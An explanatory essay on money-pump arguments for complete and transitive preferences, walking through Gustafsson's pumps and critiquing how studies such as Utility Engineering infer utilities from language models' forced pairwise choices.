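# Money pumps and incomplete preferences in the choices of language models

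## Preferences, utilities and how a language model makes a choice

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the trader, that ends with the trader paying for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational if it lets someone exploit the trader in this way. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited a colleague, Norman Dalkey. It traces the name to 1965.

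The argument entered AI research through the bolder claim that a sufficiently advanced machine would not be vulnerable to such losses, and so would act as though it were maximising a single scale of value. AI safety researchers had been discussing that claim for about fifteen years when Thornley (2023) attacked it in *There are no coherence theorems*. Experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help test the claim, since anyone can ask a model thousands of times which of two things it would pick. It is harder to say whether the answers amount to preferences of the kind the argument needs, which depends first on what a preference is.

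### Preferences over three fruits

Suppose a person is choosing among an apple, a pear and a quince, the fruits used in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The basic relation between any two of them is "at least as preferred as". It can hold in either direction alone, in both or in neither, so the person can have four possible attitudes to each pair.

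| Apple at least as preferred as pear? | Pear at least as preferred as apple? | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | prefers the apple |
| No | Yes | prefers the pear |
| Yes | Yes | is indifferent |
| No | No | has a preferential gap |

A person's preference relation consists of these facts for every pair of options. The relation is complete if, for every pair, the person either prefers one option or is indifferent, so that the last row of the table never occurs.

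Transitivity requires that if the apple is at least as preferred as the pear, and the pear is at least as preferred as the quince, then the apple is at least as preferred as the quince. Someone who prefers the apple to the pear, the pear to the quince and the quince to the apple violates transitivity, and their preferences form a cycle. If there are no ties or gaps, each of the three pairs can go either way, which gives eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles.

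Completeness and transitivity are separate requirements. The person with the cycle has complete preferences, while a person who prefers the apple to the pear but cannot compare the quince with either has incomplete preferences and no cycle.

Preferences can form a cycle even when each one is sensible enough. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case prefers less sugar for the sake of their health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three and, having a sweet tooth, prefers three. Transitivity can also fail in a milder way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker may be indifferent between every pair of neighbouring cups and still prefer the first cup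 to the thousandth.

### A gap is not a tie

Indifference and a preferential gap look alike to an observer. In both cases the person prefers neither option and, if pressed, might toss a coin. The difference appears when one option gets slightly better.

The standard case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose a person prefers neither. Now add $100 to what the legal career pays (Raz's case specifies only a slight improvement). The person prefers law with the extra $100 to law without it. If they had been indifferent between law and music, then by transitivity they would now have to prefer law with the $100 to music. But $100 is unlikely to settle the choice. If the person is still as undecided as before, they were never indifferent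 and instead had a gap in their preferences.

Thornley compares this sort of case with a choice between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills. Adding an eleventh bill to either pot settles the choice in favor of that pot, because when someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one, however small, makes them prefer it.

Gustafsson calls a slightly better version of an option A a sweetening (usually written A+) and a slightly worse version a souring (A−). By his definition, there is a gap between two options only if at least some sourings of one leave the person still without a preference between them. Without this condition, we could relabel every tie in an orderly set of preferences as a gap and change nothing else. The person would be no easier to exploit, and the distinction between ties and gaps would have no bearing on what anyone does.

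Some philosophers deny that the careers show a gap in value. They suggest that the two may be comparable even if the person doesn't know enough to see how, or that the word "better" may be too vague to give a verdict. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) takes the more common view, using the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even with perfect information about both futures, he would still be unsure how to weigh one kind of good against the other. Gaps in preference are easier to accept than gaps in value, since people often have no ranking simply because they have never needed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows which of five objects she likes best and so has no reason to rank the other four.

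An agent that is forced to choose between two options can still have a preferential gap between them. Thornley points out that such an agent may pick arbitrarily, and that an arbitrary pick is as consistent with a gap as with indifference. A questionnaire that accepts only "A" or "B" will therefore collect an answer for every pair, including pairs that the respondent does not rank.

### One number for each option

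A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option always has a larger number and options the person is indifferent between have equal numbers. If someone prefers the apple to the pear and the pear to the quince, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 20 and 1, because they only represent the order. Wang notes that economists don't claim their version of utility measures an inner sensation.

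One number per option brings completeness and transitivity with it, because numbers themselves have both properties. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and no fourth case remains to stand for a gap. And if u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C), then u(A) ≥ u(C). A cycle over the fruits would require

u(apple) > u(pear) > u(quince) > u(apple),

which makes the apple's number larger than itself. The two careers cause trouble of another kind. Give law a utility of 10 and law with the extra $100 a utility of 10.01. The natural number for music is then 10 as well, since the person prefers neither career. But that puts law with $100 above music, and the person has no such preference.

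Conversely, if a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as preferred as, including itself. If the preferences are incomplete, the most a numerical score can do is give A a larger number than B whenever the person prefers A to B, and a larger number no longer implies a preference. Researchers who fit a single utility to each option from a model's answers therefore impose completeness and transitivity on the fitted preferences.

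Once chance enters, the order of the numbers is not enough. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by their average utility, weighting each outcome's utility by its probability:

expected utility = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

If an apple has a utility of 3, a pear 2 and a quince 1, an even chance of an apple or a quince has an expected utility of 2, the same as a certain pear. If the utilities are instead 300, 20 and 1, the same gamble has an expected utility of 150.5, well above the pear's 20. Both sets of numbers rank the fruits in the same order, but they represent different attitudes to risk. Gustafsson derives expected utility theory from four basic axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The last two concern gambles.

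### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson opens his book with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The alternatives are contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. They prefer B to C and A to B because the preferred contract in each pair carries more prestige for only a little less money. The dean has heard about these preferences and asks for $20 for each swap.

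| Swap | Why the recruit agrees | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more in salary | $20 |
| C for B | more prestige for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | more prestige for $500 less | $60 |

The recruit wanted every swap, but now has the original contract and $60 less, which they consider worse than never having swapped. The dean is already suggesting contract C again.

A recruit who ranked the contracts C, B, A from best to worst would have paid $20 once, kept C and refused every later offer. Cyclic preferences let the dealer keep collecting fees. Each fee must be small enough that the recruit still prefers to swap, but even tiny fees add up if the dealer can repeat the cycle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector pays 10 cents a swap and has lost 60 cents after two cycles. A recruit who foresaw the third offer could refuse the second, but Gustafsson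 constructs further pumps to exploit people who look ahead.

### From scores to an answer

The recruit has preferences and acts on them, but any preferences of a language model have to be inferred from the text it produces. A model asked to decide between Lisbon and Barcelona continues a piece of writing and, as Wang remarks, is not actually choosing between real-world options.

The units of that writing are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in its context, meaning all the text in view at that moment, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token i with score z_i gets the probability

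p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust. The software then selects one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats until the answer is finished. Under greedy selection the software always takes the most probable token. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five.

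Suppose a prompt describes contracts A and B and asks for a single letter. The model computes a score of 2 for "A", 1 for "B", and scores so low for all other tokens that their combined probability is almost zero. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of "A" and "B" are 73% and 27%. They become 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5, and 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy selection.

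A hundred separate calls at temperature 1 would thus return about 73 A's. That share is the model's choice probability for A over B in this prompt. Greedy selection would return A all hundred times, even if the underlying split were 51 to 49, so a consistent answer can reflect only a small difference in probability.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The software selects each token of the reasoning in the same way, and an early word can affect everything after it. The final letter may then be nearly certain given the reasoning, while the reasoning varies from call to call. To estimate such a model's choice probability, an experimenter has to repeat the whole run many times and count the final answers.

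Each call starts from the context that the caller sends, and the model keeps no memory of earlier calls. Chat programs seem to remember because they send the earlier turns, or notes on them, along with each new message. If the dean's trick is replayed in a single conversation, the context includes the earlier trades. But if the three offers go out in separate calls, and each prompt names only the contract now in hand and the one on offer, the third prompt doesn't show that the model started with A or has already paid $40.

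A language model can answer the same question differently for ordinary reasons. Sampling is the main one. The context may also have changed in a way the questioner overlooked, such as the order of the two options or a standing instruction that the chat program inserts. Even greedy selection can vary on a shared server, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the server is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Companies also sometimes update a model without changing its name.

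A model that answers A 73 times and B 27 times has therefore not contradicted itself as the recruit has, because one fixed set of probabilities produces both answers. The split could reflect a mild preference for contract A, but it could equally come from a bias towards the letter "A" or the option named first, combined with either indifference or a gap between the contracts.

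## The money-pump argument for transitivity and its premises

The recruit lost $60 to the dean, but a loss alone doesn't make anyone's preferences irrational. People also lose money through bad luck, or because the other party knows more than they do. An argument that blames the preferences needs further premises, and Gustafsson lists the ones he relies on. In plain words, the argument runs:

1. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
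2. An agent that prefers one option to another would still prefer it after paying some small fee.
3. The agent knows every offer in advance and, at each one, takes into account what it would choose later.
4. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open at that point, and not on those the agent has already passed up.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
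6. Someone could make the series of offers that leads such an agent to pay.
7. If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Therefore, it is irrational to have preferences that form a cycle.

The premise about the small fee rules out escaping the dean by never paying for a swap, since anyone who really prefers A to B should be willing to pay at least a cent to get A instead. Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to be in. Most objections target the premise that options already passed up don't count, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The argument also doesn't fully establish transitivity, because transitivity rules out more than cycles.

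### A requirement is not a forecast

The argument concerns what rationality requires. Someone could accept that rationality requires transitive preferences and still reject the prediction that advanced AI systems will have them. Gustafsson says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

In a paper summarised by Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that three claims are false: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser does. If true, the three claims would together let us predict how AI systems behave.

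Even if developers trained their systems never to lose money in this way, the systems might not have transitive preferences. An agent that refuses every trade never pays the dean anything, whatever its preferences. Training would also be unlikely to remove a weakness that nobody exploits. People, too, seem to avoid being pumped continuously, a finding for which Gustafsson cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016). He doesn't see this as a problem for the argument, because he thinks people who change their preferences to escape a pump have learned from it. Still, an experimenter can't infer transitive preferences from a refusal to pay.

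### Reasoning back from the last offer

Suppose the dean explains the whole sequence at the start. The three swaps are the same as before, except that only the last one costs $20. Gustafsson insists on this disclosure because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you are irrational. Disclosure also lets the recruit avoid the pump by using backward induction. They start from the last choice, predict what they would do there, and use that prediction to make the choice before it.

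At the third offer, the recruit would be holding B and would pay $20 to swap it for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means giving up C and ending with A minus $20. The recruit likes that less than C, so they would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and ending with C. The recruit accepts it, refuses the second and leaves with C, having paid nothing, so the standard pump fails against anyone who thinks ahead.

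In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump meant to work against such people. In his version the dean still makes three offers in total, but he repeats any offer the recruit refuses. The recruit can now predict that refusing the first offer would eventually lead to B, while accepting it would lead to A minus $20. They prefer A minus $20 to B, so they accept all three swaps and pay.

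This reasoning assumes that a recruit who refused the first offer would go on to choose rationally, and would trust themselves to do so, even though refusing is supposed to be irrational. If the recruit expects to make more mistakes later, refusing may be the better choice, and the pump fails.

### The upfront pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) repaired this by reversing the order of the offers and ending them as soon as the recruit accepts one. The recruit starts with A and has up to three choices. First, they can pay $20 to keep A. If they refuse, the dean offers B in exchange for A. If they refuse again, he makes a last offer of C in exchange for A. If they refuse that too, they keep A and all their money.

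The recruit again reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. If they don't pay $20 for A at the first offer, then, they will end up with B. They prefer A minus $20 to B, so they pay.

This version improves on the persistent dean because no step requires the recruit to trust themselves after a mistake. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that refusing the first offer is rational. Then a recruit facing the second offer has made no mistake and can trust their own judgment. If refusing the second offer were rational too, the recruit would go on to take C, passing up B even though they prefer B to C. That can't be rational, so they would take B at the second offer. But then, by refusing the first offer, they have passed up A minus $20 for B, even though they prefer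 A minus $20. So refusing the first offer isn't rational.

The dean can extract any sum, however large, provided a one-cent difference never changes the recruit's preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer tree in which each offer costs a cent less than the one before and the recruit pays $1,000,000.02 at the start. That tree has about 100 million offers, but the dean would only have to make the first.

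Paying at the first offer looks sensible, given what the recruit expects to do otherwise. Some philosophers conclude that there is nothing to criticise, since the recruit could not ensure that they would refuse three times. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational but blames the preferences, because the cycle stops the recruit from relying on later refusals.

Arif Ahmed proposed a rule called self-regulation to get around the upfront pump. An agent following it avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list at the start. The recruit would not have picked A minus $20 from a list that included A, so they refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing is irrational, and he designed another pump that uses chance. In this pump, the recruit holds a ticket giving an equal chance of each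 of the three contracts. The dean offers to let them keep whatever contract the ticket yields for $20. If they refuse, he waits for the draw and then offers to swap the contract they drew for the one they prefer to it, for $40. The recruit would accept that swap in every case, so refusing the first offer also leaves them with an equal chance of each contract, but $40 poorer. Both routes end with something worse than the original ticket, so self-regulation can't rule out either, and the recruit pays the $20.

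Ahmed also answered that even if self-regulating agents with cyclic preferences are irrational, they still avoid exploitation in the simpler pump. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant, and it is irrelevant to his question of what rationality requires. It matters more for predicting what a machine will do.

### Keeping to a plan

The recruit could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even where the agent would have chosen differently without one. It conflicts with the premise that only the options still open matter, since the recruit refuses C at the last offer because of an earlier decision.

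Gustafsson distinguishes six ways to be resolute and rejects all of them as replies to the argument. The simplest is to follow the plan while still preferring to break it. He objects that the recruit's preferences are supposed to include everything the recruit cares about, so acting against them is irrational. If adopting the plan changes the recruit's preferences, the recruit avoids the money pump, but only by giving up their cyclic preferences, which is what they should do according to the argument.

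Perhaps the plan makes it impossible to deviate, as the ropes did for Odysseus when he had himself tied to the mast. But tying oneself down is an additional option that the original tree didn't contain. The recruit can use it only if the dean's tree includes it, and even then it may have drawbacks that make it unattractive.

A more promising reply is that the recruit cares about keeping to plans, or about not being money-pumped. Some philosophers treat this as a higher-order preference that overrides the others, while others include it in the description of the outcomes. On the second approach, choosing C at the last offer leads to "C, having broken my plan", which the recruit may like less than "A, having kept it". Gustafsson answers that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it, and that a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that his answer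 restricts what an agent may rationally care about, and that a purely formal decision theory imposes no such restriction.

The past does seem to matter in some cases. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has a treat for one of her two children and would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat, even though she could still give it to Benjamin and was indifferent between them before the toss. Gustafsson explains that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. This is plausible, but a recruit who cares about broken plans has preferences of the same form, so the argument comes to depend on a judgment about which differences between outcomes are legitimate.

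In the sixth, more modest version, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This does not help when preferences are cyclic, because the recruit prefers C at the last offer, but it matters for the pump against incomplete preferences, where the agent may prefer neither option.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted to an online forum, treats Decision-Tree Separability as the assumption that agents have no memory. That is too strong, because an agent may remember everything as long as the memory doesn't count as a reason for its choice. In a forum exchange about incomplete preferences, Gustafsson wrote that the earlier availability of an option should not concern an agent at a later choice. For a person, this is a claim about what is rational, but a language model called separately for each offer satisfies it simply because the earlier offers aren't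 in its context.

### From cycles to full transitivity

The upfront pump shows, at most, that preferences must not form a cycle. Mongin (2012) makes the same objection to the classic pump in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, arguing that it covers only cycles of strict preference and not other violations of transitivity.

Suppose the coffee drinker now cares only about taste. They are indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. The upfront pump works only if the agent is willing to make every swap, and this drinker may refuse two of them because they are indifferent.

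Gustafsson offers two ways to turn such preferences into a true cycle. One is to make some of the options slightly worse. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. Let A− be A minus a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. Since the agent was indifferent between C and A, it should prefer C to A−. The agent then prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A−, a cycle that the dean can exploit.

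The claim that a fee turns indifference into preference is itself a limited form of transitivity, so the method partly assumes what it is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson responds that indifference that persists despite a fee behaves like a preferential gap, so his pump against gaps would apply instead.

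His other method avoids that step by using gambles. Roll a die to decide how many lumps the coffee drinker gets:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, the first gamble gives three lumps and the second gives one, and the drinker prefers three. On the other rolls the two cups differ by a single lump, and the drinker is indifferent. The first gamble is therefore better on some rolls and no worse on any, so the drinker should prefer it. By the same reasoning they should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. The drinker will pay to go round this cycle even though all three gambles give the same one-in-three chance of each cup.

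Besides the listed premises, this argument needs the premise that an agent should prefer a gamble that is better in some events and at least as good in the rest. A defender of the coffee drinker could reject this premise by arguing that a roll-by-roll comparison leaves out that the three gambles have identical odds. So the case for full transitivity is weaker than the case against cycles.

The money-pump argument for transitivity also depends on completeness. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016, Philosophy and Phenomenological Research) returned to the choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. The undecided person's preferences can be read as incomplete, or as complete but indeterminate, meaning that one career is at least as preferred as the other but it is indeterminate which. Gustafsson argued that the money-pump argument fails if rational preferences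 may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate.

A gap can stop the pump from working. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between C and A. This violates transitivity, which requires them to prefer A to C. In the upfront pump, however, they have no preference for C at the last offer and may keep A. Charging a fee on A doesn't help the dean as it did with indifference, because there can still be a gap between C and A− when the fee is small.

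In his book six years later, Gustafsson therefore uses a separate money pump to argue for completeness before he argues for transitivity. The ban on cycles of strict preference does not depend on completeness, and neither does his extension of it to cycles in which indifference replaces some of the strict preferences. So if a rational agent may have incomplete preferences, a cycle would still count against its rationality, but preferring A to B and B to C without ranking A against C would not.

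### What a language model would have to be like

The argument assumes that the agent keeps a single preference relation throughout the offers. Gustafsson explains why by comparing a money pump with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players with different preferences both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. That outcome doesn't show that either player's preferences are irrational. The recruit's loss does suggest irrational preferences, because their earlier and later selves want the same things. If a language model's preferences change between calls, whether because of a new prompt or for another reason, a loss across three calls is more like the prisoner's dilemma than a money pump.

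A cycle in the pooled answers wouldn't show that a model's preferences are cyclic either. Gustafsson recalls an example from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. A third of the voters rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of them favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. If each call to a model drew one of these three rankings at random, most answers on each pair would fit a cycle, even though none of the rankings contains one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests transitivity on sets of three choices. If the first two put A above B and B above C, the third must put A above C. Each set of answers clearly passes or fails, but a failure would count against the model's preferences only if the same preferences lay behind all three answers.

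The model's choices must also reveal what it prefers. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A recruit who pays $20 for a contract gives fairly good evidence of such a ranking. A model's reply of "B" is weaker evidence, because it might come from a habit of choosing the second option.

Gustafsson notes that giving money away is not irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it, so the dean's $20 fee matters only because the recruit would rather keep the money. A language model that accepts a $20 charge in a prompt has no money of its own to lose. Before counting the charge as a loss, an experimenter would need to check that the model picks A over A minus $20 when offered both. The fee must also be small enough that the model still picks A minus $20 over B.

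The options have to remain the same from one offer to the next, which is easy to get wrong. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences need not form a cycle if the person cares about cowardice, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. The person is then comparing four outcomes, not three. Similarly, by the third offer in a chat, contract A may have become "the contract I gave up two messages ago". Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. Without some such rule, any cycle could be explained away by describing the options more finely, but a rule that allowed too few distinctions would lead an experimenter to find cycles in people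 like Broome's traveller.

The standard pump needs nothing more, since it works on an agent that considers each offer as if it were the last. But it proves little about such an agent, which doesn't know what the dean will offer next. To run the upfront pump on a language model, an experimenter would have to describe all three offers in the first prompt. The model would then have to predict its own answers to later prompts and act on that prediction. A model that pays in the standard pump may only have lacked information about the later offers. A model that refuses to pay in the upfront pump may have transitive preferences, or it may have failed to work backwards from the last offer.

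## Collecting pairwise choices and stated utilities

To run a money pump on a language model, an experimenter first has to find out what it would choose from many pairs of options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Utility Engineering*, released in February 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year. They concluded that language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable.

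### Asking for one letter

Mazeika and colleagues began with 500 short descriptions of possible events, which they call outcomes. In some, "you" receive something, such as a kayak or $500,000. Others are pieces of news, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact.

Each prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, so the model can't answer "neither" or "I have no view" without disobeying the prompt.

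Models sometimes favor one answer letter, so the researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1. Suppose a model picks the apple over the pear nine times out of ten when the apple comes first, and six times out of ten when it comes second. The model has then picked the apple in 15 of 20 answers, so the apple's choice probability is 0.75.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, which would require about 2.5 million calls at 20 calls per pair. Mazeika and colleagues tested 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total. They compared each outcome with two others picked at random and fitted an initial set of utilities. Then they added pairs in batches of 500, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is harder to predict.

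### From counts to utilities

A choice probability of 0.75 doesn't fit the simplest kind of utility function, under which the better option would win every time. Researchers therefore use a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility drawn at random. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). For every choice, the model of choice draws one value from each outcome's curve and picks the outcome with the larger value. The probability of picking x over y is then

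P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the apple's mean is 1, the pear's is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the apple wins Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. With variances of 2 it would win only 69% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances, 1,000 numbers in all for 500 outcomes, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

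The Bradley-Terry model is a common alternative that uses a single number u for each option:

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))).

This is the softmax formula with a temperature of 1 and only two options. If the apple's number is one higher than the pear's, the language model should choose the apple 73% of the time. If the pear's number is also one higher than the quince's, the language model must choose the apple over the quince 88% of the time. The Thurstonian model allows more variation in that last percentage, because each outcome can have its own variance.

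Both models' predictions depend only on the differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction, so a fitted utility of zero doesn't mean that an outcome is worthless to the language model.

Like an ordinary utility function, neither formula can represent a cycle. Suppose a language model picks the apple over the pear, the pear over the quince and the quince over the apple, each in 70% of trials. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three fruits the same utility and predicts an even split on every pair. Someone who saw only the fitted utilities would conclude that the model was indifferent.

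Experimenters therefore have to test the fitted utilities on pairs they didn't use to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues held out randomly chosen pairs and used the fitted utilities to predict which outcome in each pair the model would choose more often. For GPT-4o, the predictions were correct 92% of the time.

### Coherence and exam scores

The experiment covered 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, all from 2024 or earlier. They ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same analysis on answers chosen by coin toss.

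| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin tosses | Correlation with exam score, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.76 |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle (base-10 logarithm) | −1.61 | −0.484 | −0.79 |

To measure transitivity, they drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that the choices formed a cycle. They report that it falls below 1% for the largest models. Converted from logarithms, the table's figures are about 2.5% for GPT-4o and 33% for the coin tosses, so GPT-4o did not get below 1%. Some of those cycles may be due to chance, because each pair was sampled 20 times, and simply counting cycles doesn't distinguish these from the rest.

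The exam in the last column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence grows with scale, but their charts plot coherence against MMLU scores. Models with high scores tend to be larger, but they also differ in their training data and in how well they follow instructions. A model that reads both options correctly and reliably returns the letter of the one it prefers will give more consistent answers, whatever its preferences are. The correlations are strong, but they don't establish that size is the cause.

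Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in models with higher MMLU scores. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also trained simple linear formulas to predict the utilities from a model's internal activations. The predictions were near chance for a small model and almost as good as the fitted utilities for a large one.

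### What the completeness measure counts

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the usual way, but they measure it by average confidence. For each pair, they take the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome, then average these shares over all pairs. A pair's share can range from 50% for an even split to 100% for a unanimous choice. The apple and the pear, with 15 answers to 5, would contribute 75%.

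The coin tosses scored 58.7% because 20 tosses seldom split exactly ten to ten. The expected score for a fair coin is 58.8%.

So the measure reflects how lopsided the answers are, which is different from completeness. Someone who is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but would score 50%, or a little more by luck. The person who can't rank a career in law against one in music has incomplete preferences, but if they answer "law" every time they have to pick, perhaps because it comes first in the alphabet, the pair scores 100%.

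Mazeika and colleagues call average confidence a proxy and acknowledge that decisive answers might be "merely random arrangements". In an appendix, they also mention that an agent might not decide between some outcomes, which would leave links missing from its preference graph. But a forced choice adds a link for every pair the experimenter asks about. The strong correlation with MMLU scores shows that more capable models give more decisive answers, but not whether they have fewer preferential gaps.

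### Does a forced choice manufacture a ranking?

When the paper came out, critics made a broader objection to forcing a choice. A person who thinks a question is badly posed, or who would rather do nothing than bring about either outcome, will still pick A or B if they have to, but their answer may have little to do with what they would do if the choice were real. The critics suspected that the same was true of language models, and that the experimenters were turning such answers into a ranking.

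Mazeika and colleagues reply that a random utility model already allows for answers that don't reflect a preference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. Averaging the two orders gives an even split, which the fitted model treats as indifference. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" on pairs where it had no clear preference. Across many models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders. They take this as evidence that models express indifference by sticking to one letter.

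This result is a good answer to the objection that every forced answer counts as a preference. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because a preferential gap would also produce an even split. GPT-4o's choices changed when the money more than tripled or fell by two-thirds, but changes that large can determine the choice even when there is a gap. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, an experimenter would have to test a much smaller change, such as to $3,010.

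The accuracy on held-out pairs is also evidence that the ranking is not purely an artefact. If GPT-4o had answered arbitrarily, nobody could have predicted 92% of its choices from its answers to other questions. But we can't infer from the accuracy what produces the ranking. A model that always picked whichever event sounds more pleasant would also be predictable, and it might ignore that rule when asked to spend someone's money.

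The dispute matters most for the paper's best-known result. According to *Utility Engineering* (2025), in its preprint version, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. No prompt offered GPT-4o that trade. The researchers asked it to compare different numbers of people from different countries, fitted utilities to the answers, and then fitted a curve for each country X,

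U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have equal utility.

The logarithm can turn a modest difference in utility into a large ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 for both countries and their values of b differ by 0.92. The exchange rate is then exp(0.92 / 0.4), or about ten to one. Under the Thurstonian formula, with variances of 0.5, the model would choose the life with the higher utility over the other 82% of the time. To use the ten-to-one rate in a money pump, an experimenter would have to offer the model that trade and see whether it accepts.

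### Asking for a price

An experimenter can also ask the model directly for a number, such as the most it would pay for an item. Unlike fitted utilities, these stated prices can contradict one another and the model's choices, so they are a separate kind of evidence.

A model's choices may also carry very little information. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows its tests from economists who use surveys to value things that have no market price. Models voted on a yearly tax tied to a watershed, the land that drains into a river, and the researchers checked whether support fell as the tax rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra behaved more like people with a budget. At $3,000, support fell to zero for Claude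 Sonnet 5 and to 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The same researchers checked whether models would pay more for a whole region than for a watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons.

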